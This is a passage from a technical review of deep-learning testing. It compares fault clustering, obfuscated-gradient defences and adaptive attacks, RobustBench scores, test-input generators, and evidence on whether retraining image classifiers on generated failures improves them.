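Clustering the failing pictures gave between 85 and 187 faults across six combinations of network and dataset. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the method an approximation, but they cite earlier work which found that pictures in the same cluster fail for the same reason and pictures in different clusters fail for different reasons.

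They used the estimate to compare ways of choosing pictures from a large unlabelled collection. Labelling is expensive, so the developer wants a small set that exposes many faults. For a chosen set $S$ that exposes the faults $F_S$, out of all the faults $F$ in the collection, the fault detection rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR}(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)}$$

The denominator is the largest number of faults that a set of this size could expose. If the collection contains four faults and the developer picks three pictures, two of which fail because of the same fault while the third passes, the rate is 1/3.

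DeepGD, tested here by its own developers, selects images for which the network's predictions are uncertain and whose VGG-16 features differ from one another. With 100 images, it detected between 39% and 59% of the possible faults. Selection by neuron coverage averaged about 13%, and random selection 12%. This is further evidence that neuron coverage doesn't lead to varied failures, although the experiment only selected existing images and didn't generate new ones.

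The gap between DeepGD and random selection mostly reflects the number of errors each one finds. For one CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy, 100 random pictures should contain about 14 errors. Random selection exposed 11 faults, so few of its errors were repeats. DeepGini, which considers only how unsure the network is, exposed 56 faults, and DeepGD, which also looks for variety, exposed 57. Looking for variety made a larger difference on one MNIST network, where the fault detection rate was 28% for DeepGini and 42% for DeepGD. Repeats are a much more serious problem for test generators, which can produce hundreds of altered copies of one seed.

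The main objection to fault clustering is that the number of clusters depends on the chosen features. VGG-16 was trained on photographs of objects, so its features may not capture the properties that mislead a digit classifier. The wrong label is the only information in the features about the network under test. Two networks could assign the same wrong labels to the same images for different internal reasons and still get the same clusters.

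Including the labels also tends to split mistakes with a single cause across several clusters. Suppose a network associates cloudy skies with castles, so it labels both palaces and churches as castles on cloudy days. One change to the training data might repair both mistakes, but the pictures fall into separate clusters because their correct labels differ. Using other features would also change the count. ATS, a rival selection method, defines its fault patterns from the network's output probabilities and doesn't use VGG-16.

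The comparison also somewhat favours DeepGD, because it selects pictures with varied VGG-16 features and the evaluation clusters pictures by the same features. With 100 pictures, its average lead over the second-best black-box method was only 2 percentage points, so another choice of features might reverse it. A developer who wants to rely on cluster counts could test directly whether different clusters have different causes. She could retrain her network on part of one cluster and check whether the rest of that cluster improves while the others stay the same.

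Clustering is still better than treating 5,000 near-copies as 5,000 bugs. Grouping tool A's failures by seed would reduce them to 10, and clustering might reduce them further. The number of clusters is useful for comparing tools under one fixed set of features, but it is not a property of the network the way the number of faulty lines is a property of a program.

### Defences that hid their gradients

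Attack success rates avoid the problem of near-copies, but they have misled robustness researchers. Several defences appeared to resist attacks when they had only made failing inputs harder to find.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network classifies the picture, and the network makes a mistake whenever one particular pixel rounds to 0.4 or less. In the seed, this pixel is 0.52. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker can lower it to 0.42, which rounds to 0.4 and causes an error. But a tiny change to 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD started from the seed never moves. Its success rate is 0% even though the seed is vulnerable. An attacker could find this error by trying a few values for the pixel, but that isn't feasible when the mistake depends on thousands of pixels at once.

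Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied this problem in defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They examined nine defences that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three kinds that they identified:

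- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence changes the network or the picture at random.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, often because the defence feeds its own output back into the network many times.

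Athalye and colleagues developed attacks against all three. For the rounding defence, an attacker can run the picture through the real network but compute the gradient as though the rounding step weren't there, an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The approximate gradient points towards a darker pixel, and the attacker finds the error at 0.42. Against a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

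Black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail is a warning sign, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so her best attack should never do worse. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading her. Researchers came to treat five such signs as a sufficient test for gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still fail against an attack designed for it.

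An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. By 2020, most papers on new defences tried at least one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences, although all thirteen papers had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have broken every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This limits what a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can establish about a defence.

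Test generators that follow gradients have the same problem. On a network with hidden gradients, such a tool would report few failures, and a developer could mistake this for a good result. A fuzzer that applies random transformations wouldn't have this problem, which is a reason to run one alongside a gradient-based tool even if the fuzzer is slower.

Robustness researchers responded with stricter evaluation rules. A paper on a defence should include an attack built to defeat that defence and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. The leaderboard RobustBench generally accepts only networks that have nonzero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output each time for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. They exclude some defences that may work, but they make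 the remaining scores easier to trust.

### RobustBench in April 2026

RobustBench lists two figures for each network, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. It ranks networks by the second figure. In a copy of the leaderboard from 2 April 2026, the networks for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel include these:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
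|---|---|---|---|
| First place, published 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| First-place network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, whose figure stayed close to the 46% they reported in 2017. The top-ranked network was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

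MeanSparse shows why the leaderboard needs the last column. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, and under AutoAttack it seemed to raise the first-place network's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack with BPDA then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. On another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy seemed to rise from 71.07% to 72.08% but fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 42.67% for the network without MeanSparse. With MeanSparse, it lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack.

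*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still used the uncorrected figure of 75.28% when it named the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10. For k-Winners-Take-All, even the corrected figure of 7.40% may be too high, since according to RobustBench an adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

Evaluations can also produce different scores when they use less computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images and omitted one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

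The success rate has a further weakness when someone uses it to compare networks. It counts only seeds that the network classifies correctly, so a network can score well by being right about very little. For a test set with accuracy $a$ on unaltered pictures,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = a \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

One small network on RobustBench, trained to allow a proof of robustness, has an accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%. Attacks therefore succeed on 27% of the images it classifies correctly. Another network has an accuracy of 87.03% and a robust accuracy of 49.25%, so attacks succeed on 43%. The success rate makes the small network look safer, although the other network gives more correct answers with and without an attack. Success rates are suitable for comparing attacks on one network, but robust accuracy is better for comparing networks.

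Robust accuracy still doesn't show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones, including 41 for which he had results from exactly the same design after ordinary training. Those 41 were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than their ordinary versions. A developer who expects few attackers may reasonably decide that this loss is too large.

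### Four generators compared in 2025

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, from April 2025, compares four tools by the share of seed inputs they turn into failures. This share is easier to compare with an attack success rate than a bug count is. A 2018 paper on generating adversarial examples introduced one of the tools, AdvGAN, as an attack, and testing researchers later adopted it. The others are DeepHunter, Sinvad and DeepFault. DeepFault looks for neurons that behave differently when the network is wrong, then changes the image to activate them.

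For each of three datasets, the researchers used one network and drew ten groups of 100 correctly classified seeds. They ran each tool with its default settings and averaged the results. They measured naturalness by LPIPS, the distance between the features that a network computes for the seed and for the changed picture, so a lower value means the two look more alike. They measured diversity by the spread in the size of the changes.

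| Dataset | Tool | Seeds broken | Generated inputs that fail | LPIPS | Average change | Spread of changes | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.15 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.178 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
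| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.04% | 5.97% | 0.23 | 4.47 | 1.81 | 46.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 | 0.51 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinvad | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 | 4.93 | 87 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 0.22 | 12.26 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 | 0.3 | 743.35 |
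| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 60 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite | 0.0 | 540 |

No tool did best on every dataset. AdvGAN succeeded on the most MNIST seeds, and its images also stayed closest to the seeds. DeepFault was almost useless on MNIST but succeeded on 90% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, taking about a second for each. Sinvad's perfect success rate on ImageNet is worthless because the tool produced invalid images, such as entirely black ones, but it would rank first if validity weren't checked.

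On CIFAR-10, Sinvad broke only 52.3% of the seeds, although 80.2% of the inputs it generated caused failures. These failures must therefore be concentrated on the seeds it could break, as with tool A. DeepHunter shows the opposite pattern. Many of its attempts were unsuccessful, but they were spread over seeds that it often broke eventually.

The success rates don't show only how well each tool searched, because the tools weren't all limited to the same set of allowed changes. On MNIST, DeepFault's average change was 0.13 and Sinvad's was 9.41. DeepFault may have searched badly, or there may have been few failures to find among such small changes. The comparison has neither a common limit for all four tools nor a PGD run under that limit as a reference, and researchers would need both to tell which explanation is right.

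The measures of naturalness and diversity are also weak. An unaltered copy of the seed would have a perfect LPIPS score of zero, and a small edit that changes the true label could score almost as well. Diversity is measured by the spread in the size of changes, so ten pictures with ten different kinds of damage would count as having no diversity if the damage were equally large in each.

If the times are per seed, dividing them by the success rates gives the time each tool needed per ImageNet seed it broke: about 3 minutes for AdvGAN (60 seconds divided by 0.32), 29 minutes for DeepFault and 53 minutes for DeepHunter. AdvGAN is fast because it generates a picture in a single pass, which comes from its design as an attack. DeepHunter mutates pictures repeatedly, which is slow when both the pictures and the network are large.

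### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Counts, success rates and cluster counts do not reflect how often a failing input would occur in use. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* argues that a test case matters in proportion to the likelihood of the situation it represents, but none of its measures include this likelihood. Software engineers describe this likelihood with an operational profile, which lists the conditions a program will meet and the probability of each.

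If condition $c$ occurs with probability $p_c$ and the network fails on a share $q_c$ of the pictures taken under it, the expected failure rate in use is

$$\sum_c p_c \, q_c$$

A network that reads road signs might operate in daylight 90% of the time, at dusk 9% of the time and in fog 1% of the time. It might misread 1% of the signs in daylight, 5% at dusk and 40% in fog.

| Condition | Share of use | Signs misread | Contribution to failures in use |
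|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Dusk | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Fog | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

The expected failure rate is 1.75%, and just over half of all failures happen in daylight. A test generator would find failures most easily in fog, so a developer who relied on either a count or a success rate would focus there. The profile suggests starting with daylight, unless failures in fog cause worse accidents. To account for that, she would also have to weight each failure by the harm it does.

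The rarity of a condition in the operational profile doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose the conditions. If she can wait for fog, the relevant failure rate is 40%. If she can also alter the picture, the relevant rate is the share of signs for which some allowed alteration causes a failure. An attack success rate estimates this share. Robustness researchers therefore have good reason to ignore how common an input is when they study security.

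Applying a profile to generated inputs is difficult because the probability that a camera will record one exact picture is practically zero. A tester has to group pictures into conditions such as fog or dusk, and the choice of groups affects the result, just as the choice of features affects fault clusters. Weighting each picture by its realism would give almost no weight to the odd-looking palace that the network labels a castle when clouds appear, yet the same mistake may affect ordinary photographs taken on cloudy days. The weight should depend on how often the cause of a failure matters in use, which a tester can estimate only after finding out which ordinary pictures share that cause.

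## Whether retraining on generated failures improves a model

To repair a network after finding failures, robustness researchers use adversarial training, while testing researchers mostly add the failing inputs to the training data and train again. Several testing researchers have reported large improvements, but most of these improvements have simpler explanations that the experiments didn't rule out. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) tested some of these explanations and found that more training or ordinary data augmentation often worked as well as inputs chosen by a test metric, or better.

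### How retraining differs from adversarial training

Retraining starts from a network with weights $\theta_0$. The test generator produces $m$ failing inputs, $x'_1$ to $x'_m$, against those weights. The training program then looks for new weights that keep the loss low on both the $n$ original pictures and the failures:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, x'_j, y_j)$$

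The failures stay the same while the weights change, whereas adversarial training generates new ones at every step.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows why this matters. Its margin is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it makes a mistake when the margin is negative. The seed is (1, 1), and each input may change by up to 0.8. The table gives the margins.

| Weights | Seed (1, 1) | Generated failure (0.2, 1.8) | Worst allowed input |
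|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, −1) | 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| After retraining: (−1, 3) | 2 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| After adversarial training: (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Retraining on the generated failure can produce the weights in the second row. A tester who checked the new network on the old failure would find nothing wrong, but the network now fails by just as much on the mirror-image input (1.8, 0.2). Adversarial training would find that input and push the weights towards values like those in the third row, where no allowed change causes an error.

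Repeated retraining narrows the gap. In this example, a second round would add (1.8, 0.2) to the training data, and any weights that classify both failures correctly also withstand every other allowed change. Changes in far more directions can make an image network fail, so a few rounds are unlikely to be enough.

A practical advantage of a fixed batch is that it can come from a slow generator. In the 2025 comparison of four tools, DeepHunter took 1,080 seconds per picture on ImageNet. At that speed, 1,000 pictures take 12.5 days, so it would be impractical to generate them again each time the weights change.

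### What the tools' developers report

Pei and colleagues retrained networks on failures from DeepXplore, and Tian and colleagues did the same with DeepTest. Two later tools come from Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*. Their main claims rest on different baselines and test sets:

| Tool | Reported gain | Baseline | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
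| DeepXplore | 1–3% more accuracy than the baselines | Equal numbers of random or adversarial pictures | MNIST digits |
| DeepTest | Up to 46% better accuracy | The network before retraining | Generated road images left out of retraining, and their originals |
| CAGFuzz | Accuracy from 77.26% to 95.96% on one network | The network before retraining | The original test set plus generated pictures left out of retraining |
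| RobOT | 67.02% more robustness | The network before retraining, and inputs chosen by DeepGini | FGSM and PGD examples |

DeepXplore has the best baseline of the four. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated failures to the 60,000 MNIST training digits and trained three networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data). They compared this with adding random or adversarial pictures instead, so the extra epochs alone can't explain the difference in results.

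The gain is still surprisingly large, because 100 pictures are less than 0.2% of the training data. In the paper's other experiments, the MNIST networks classified over 98% of test digits correctly, so they could improve by less than two points. A 3% difference therefore means that these networks started out less accurate, the test pictures were harder, or the baselines made the networks worse.

DeepXplore labels the generated images by a majority vote of the networks. This avoids manual labeling, but it also trains a network to repeat any mistake that most of the others make.

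Pei and colleagues also used generated failures to find bad training data. They trained one network on correct MNIST labels and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated pictures that the first network called 9 and the second called 1, and the researchers then searched for the most similar training pictures. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. A developer could remove such pictures instead of adding new ones, but would first need a network trained on clean data.

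For DeepTest, Tian and colleagues added artificial rain and fog to the images from one recording. They retrained a steering network on the original training data and a random 66% of the altered images, then tested it on the other 34% and their unaltered versions. On unaltered images, the mean squared error fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, so the 46% improvement must come from the images with rain or fog. Neighbouring frames of a recording are often almost identical, so a random split can put nearly the same scene in both the training and test sets. The experiment shows that training in artificial weather helps a network steer in the same artificial weather, probably on the same stretch of road.

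CAGFuzz slightly alters a picture by sending it through two generative networks. The first converts it to resemble pictures from another part of the dataset, and the second converts it back. The tool keeps the new picture if it raises neuron coverage. Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on the original training set plus 65% of the generated pictures, then tested them on the original test set plus the other 35%.

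The two accuracies in the table come from different test sets. The network scored 77.26% on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 75.86% when the generated pictures were added to it. Both figures are low for CIFAR-10, where RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network at 94.78%, so better ordinary training could have produced much of the gain from retraining. CAGFuzz also makes several versions of each picture, so close copies can end up in both the training and test data.

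A second CAGFuzz experiment used very little data. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 digits and tested on 40. One network reached 59% accuracy with the original digits, 70.6% when they added an FGSM example of each, and 72.6% when they added CAGFuzz examples instead. The two-point difference between FGSM and CAGFuzz is less than one test digit, although the figures are averages over five training runs. Doubling such a small training set would probably help regardless of where the extra images came from.

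In the fairest CAGFuzz experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the same number of pictures from each of four tools to the training data, one tool at a time, and trained for five epochs. CAGFuzz gave the highest final accuracy. One of the other tools was a substitute for DeepHunter that applied eight image transformations, which is close to ordinary data augmentation.

### RobOT and Sensei, two tools closer to adversarial training

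RobOT comes closest to robustness research in how it chooses its tests. Wang and colleagues start from the min-max objective of adversarial training and conclude that a useful test is one that produces a high loss. For a seed $x_0$ and a generated input $x'$, they estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set, using the gradient $g$ at $x'$:

$$c(x') = \max_{\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x', g \rangle$$

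A value of zero means that, judging by the gradient, the search can't raise the loss further. For $\ell_2$ changes, the paper simplifies this to $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, but the exact answer is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2 - \langle x' - x_0, g\rangle$. Suppose the input is a single number, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the loss rises with a slope of 2. At the upper edge of the allowed set, the value should be 0 because the loss can't rise further, but the simplified formula gives 2. The simplified formula measures only how steep the loss is, which may still help to select useful tests, though for a different reason from the one in the paper.

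RobOT generates inputs, adds them to the training data, retrains, and repeats until the network is robust enough on a separate validation set. Wang and colleagues ran its generator and ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, for the same amount of time. After 20 minutes, RobOT had produced fewer inputs on average (13,667 against 17,864), but retraining on them raised robustness by 51.1%, compared with 34.17% for ADAPT. This is good evidence that guiding generation by loss, as RobOT does, works better than guiding it by coverage when the aim is to withstand attacks.

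The evidence that the retrained networks are robust is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested them with FGSM and PGD at the same settings they had used to make the retraining examples. For CIFAR-10, FGSM changed each pixel by 0.01, about a third of the usual limit of 8/255. The paper's definition of robustness requires attacking the network being evaluated, but it describes a single validation set for each dataset. If those examples came from attacks on the original network, the retrained network was never tested against an attack designed for it. In the two-input example, the retrained classifier would get a perfect score on such a test.

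Retraining with RobOT barely changed accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, from 90.39% to 90.13%. The adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's comparison lost 7.9 percentage points on average. RobOT may improve robustness with less loss of accuracy, or the retrained networks may have gained little robustness against stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues didn't include an adversarially trained network, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

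Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, moved the search into training. Their tool, Sensei, uses a genetic algorithm to choose the most suitable variant of each training picture, but often skips this step to save time. The method resembles adversarial training but uses random mutation and selection instead of gradients.

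*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation* takes its reasoning from automatic program repair. A repair tool given only a few tests may produce a program that passes those tests but fails others, much as a network can overfit its training images. Generating extra tests is meant to prevent both problems.

An industrial case study, *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, compared a genetic algorithm for data augmentation with two random methods. The genetic algorithm produced a more robust image classifier than the random methods, which suggests that the search does more than add variety to the training data. The developers interviewed for the study also wanted augmentation that doesn't slow training and works for many tasks.

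### Other explanations for a gain

When a retrained network does better, the generated failures may not be the reason. Four other explanations are common, and each requires its own control:

- **Extra epochs.** The network may simply have needed more training. The control is to train it for the same number of extra epochs on the original data.
- **Ordinary data augmentation.** Randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of the training pictures often improve a network too, so the tester should compare her failures with the same number of these copies.
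- **Reused seeds.** If the tester makes failures from test pictures, trains on them, and then tests on the same pictures, the network has already seen close copies with their answers. She should generate failures from the training set and keep the test set apart.
- **Weak attacks at evaluation.** A network can withstand FGSM and still fail against a better attack. The tester should therefore use AutoAttack, or an attack designed for the repair.

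Goodfellow and colleagues included an early control of this kind when they compared training on FGSM examples with training on random noise.

### An audit of 30 testing papers

Ghamizi and colleagues collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined the 30 that appeared in leading software engineering conferences and journals. They asked whether the work in each paper had improved any of three properties of a network: correctness (accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data), generalisation (accuracy on data of a slightly different kind), and robustness (accuracy under small changes to the input).

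Of the 30 papers, 21 improved none of these properties. Nineteen of those 21 proposed ways to generate inputs and, according to Ghamizi and colleagues, evaluated the inputs only by how much they increased coverage. None of the 30 papers measured whether the new inputs improved generalisation.

The other nine papers had few of the controls above. Seven tested the retrained network on the same seeds that produced the retraining data, while two held out some test images. Seven also did not check whether extra epochs could explain the improvement. Three used basic image transformations during retraining, and none used the best augmentation methods available. No paper compared its repair with adversarial training where that comparison was relevant, and none of the 30 used the strongest attacks of its time.

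Many of the networks were also easy to improve. Fourteen papers trained their own networks, and 12 of these either used no data augmentation or didn't mention it. The same number didn't report tuning settings such as the learning rate. A poorly trained network has more errors to find and more room to improve, so almost any repair will appear effective.

Ghamizi and colleagues also judged the measures of success in 16 papers, including raw bug counts, to be unsuitable. They found no paper that checked whether the generated inputs had valid labels and resembled the intended data.

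They argue that testing should count as useful only if it could help improve the network, and they give adversarial attacks followed by adversarial training as the example to follow. But a developer can also act on a failure without retraining, for instance by telling users not to rely on the network in fog. The 21 papers that improved no property may still have helped developers in this way, if the failures they found were real.

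The audit's counts need some caution because a few contradict each other. Its table lists four papers that improved correctness and five that improved robustness, but the text reverses these numbers. The audit also counts 22 papers that evaluated robustness improvements only on undefended networks, which can't be right if at most five improved robustness. Most of the counts for retraining are consistent, so the general lack of controls is still clear.

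### Repairing six networks with and without test metrics

Ghamizi and colleagues then tried several repairs on six CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, one with ordinary training and five already adversarially trained. They tested the measures that test generators use to choose inputs, rather than running whole generators: neuron coverage, surprise adequacy, DeepGini and RobOT's first-order loss.

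They first checked whether the measures could find groups of pictures with many errors by dividing 1,000 pictures into 40 groups and comparing each group's score with the network's accuracy on it. For pictures with corruptions such as altered brightness, no correlation was stronger than 0.46 at the default settings. The results also depended heavily on those settings. On one network under AutoAttack, the correlation between neuron coverage and accuracy was −0.692 with an activation threshold of 0.25 but 0.792 with a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who picked the wrong threshold would look for errors in the wrong groups.

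To repair each network, they fine-tuned it for 40 epochs, continuing training from its existing weights. One version used the full original training set. The others used half of that set, plus pictures made or selected from the other half. The table gives the undefended network's accuracy after each repair.

| Data for fine-tuning | Unaltered pictures | Corrupted pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
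| No fine-tuning | 94.8% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Full training set | 94.6% | 70.4% | 2.2% |
| Half, plus automatic augmentation | 93.9% | 67.2% | 1.2% |
| Half, plus PGD examples | 93.0% | 73.9% | 3.1% |
| Half, plus pictures chosen by neuron coverage | 93.7% | 62.9% | 1.4% |
| Half, plus pictures chosen by surprise adequacy | 89.5% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
| Half, plus pictures chosen by DeepGini | 93.1% | 62.3% | 1.5% |
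| Half, plus pictures chosen by first-order loss | 12.3% | 10.3% | 3.6% |

Retraining with neuron coverage raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 5.4 percentage points, while the same number of extra epochs on the original data raised it by 12.9. A paper that compared the network only before and after retraining could have credited coverage with the 5.4-point gain. No repair in the table made the network robust to AutoAttack.

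Ghamizi and colleagues then repeated the repairs with adversarial fine-tuning, which also trained the networks on PGD examples made from the selected pictures. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench names the five defended networks after researchers who trained them.

| Network | Before | No test metric | Neuron coverage | Surprise adequacy | DeepGini | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
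| Ordinary training | 0% | 36.6% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 54.2% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 57.8% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Rebuffi | 66.6% | 54.5% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| Gowal, larger | 66.1% | 64.8% | 63.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 5.1% |
| Gowal, smaller | 63.4% | 62.2% | 57.0% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

In 22 of the 24 comparisons, adversarial fine-tuning gave lower robust accuracy when a test metric chose the pictures than when no metric was used. Neuron coverage did worse on all six networks. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "always" gives the best improvement, but the two Gowal networks are exceptions. DeepGini beat fine-tuning without a metric by 1.4 points on the larger network (14 of the 1,000 test pictures), and surprise adequacy beat it by 1.7 points on the smaller one (17 pictures).

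Adversarial fine-tuning also doesn't reliably improve a network that is already robust. Even without a test metric, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on four of the five defended networks. Leaving any of those four unchanged would have worked better, or almost as well.

The metrics helped more on corrupted pictures. Three defended networks reached their highest accuracy on these after adversarial fine-tuning with a metric. The largest gain was on the Rebuffi network, which scored 76.9% with neuron coverage, compared with 71.6% without a metric and 72.6% before any fine-tuning. A test metric may therefore improve robustness to one kind of change while reducing robustness to another.

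After fine-tuning with neuron coverage, the originally undefended network scored 67.9% against FGSM but only 23.8% against AutoAttack. Testing with FGSM alone would have made it look fairly robust.

The results looked even better when Ghamizi and colleagues tested on the seeds that had produced the retraining data. They repeated the adversarial fine-tuning on four networks with three of the metrics, and accuracy rose in every case, both on unaltered pictures and under AutoAttack. The table gives the results for neuron coverage under AutoAttack.

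| Network | Separate test pictures | Reused seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| Engstrom | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Carmon | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| Gowal, smaller | 57.0% | 87.4% |

With DeepGini, the smaller Gowal network rose from 57.6% to 96.2%. That is more than 20 points above the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, so the network must have memorized the test images.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

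The main problem with the comparison is that the versions may have trained on different amounts of data. Ghamizi and colleagues write that the metric-guided versions used half of the training set plus 10% of the other half, which would be 27,500 images, compared with 50,000 for fine-tuning on the full set. They also say that every version trained on the same amount of different data, which is hard to reconcile with this description. Less data alone could explain some of the lower scores, especially under adversarial fine-tuning, because robust networks benefit greatly from extra data.

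Another result fits this explanation. When the Carmon network was fine-tuned without adversarial examples, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 59.5% to 6.6% with the full training set, but only to 57.2% with a smaller set selected using neuron coverage. The selected pictures may have preserved robustness, or the smaller set may have led to fewer weight updates, giving the network less opportunity to lose its existing robustness.

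The experiment shows convincingly that a network can improve without any test metric. It is weaker evidence that the metrics themselves do harm, because it included no version with randomly chosen pictures to help separate the effect of a metric from the effect of the amount of data.

Some of the fine-tuning also seems to have failed. With first-order loss, the ordinary network and the larger Gowal network fell to about 10% accuracy on unaltered pictures, no better than guessing among ten classes. These results shouldn't count against RobOT, particularly since the experiment didn't run RobOT's generator.

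PGD also gave implausible results on the ordinary network. After adversarial fine-tuning without a metric, this network scored 85.0% against PGD but 68.9% against FGSM, although PGD is the stronger attack and used the same limit. Either PGD ran badly or its gradients were misleading. The AutoAttack figure of 36.6% is more credible. A smaller discrepancy is that the Carmon network's original accuracy on unaltered pictures is 91.9% in one table and 89.7% in another.

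The 2023 version of the paper is a preprint that still has the publisher's placeholder names and keywords. Ghamizi and colleagues shared their code and list of papers, and they report that results varied by less than one percentage point across five repetitions. But all six networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the study doesn't test whole tools. A generator such as CAGFuzz or Sensei might produce better retraining data than the metrics could select from existing images.

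### Whether later papers use the controls

Some later studies still rely on weaker evidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced Aster, a tool that replaces a fuzzer's seeds with more productive ones. They report that the retrained networks became more robust to FGSM and PGD, the same two attacks as in the RobOT experiments. *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (2023) presents a coverage-guided generator. Its main result is a coverage increase of up to 26%, and it does not claim that the tested network improved.

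Other studies make better comparisons. *Styx*, an earlier tool that slightly changes the pixels of training pictures, came with a preliminary comparison against adversarial training methods. In 2024, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used their selection method, DeepGD, to choose extra training pictures, and they report that it guided retraining better than the other selection methods they tried. This comparison tests whether the choice of pictures matters. The experiment of Ghamizi and colleagues couldn't test that because it had no random baseline. However, DeepGD selects from existing pictures, so its results don't show whether retraining on generated failures helps.

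*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares four tools using measures that don't require retraining. A developer could use these measures to choose the tool that finds the most failures on her network, but she would still have to run a controlled comparison herself to learn whether training on those failures repairs the network better than an equal amount of adversarial training.

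## Whether the improvement reaches changes not used in retraining

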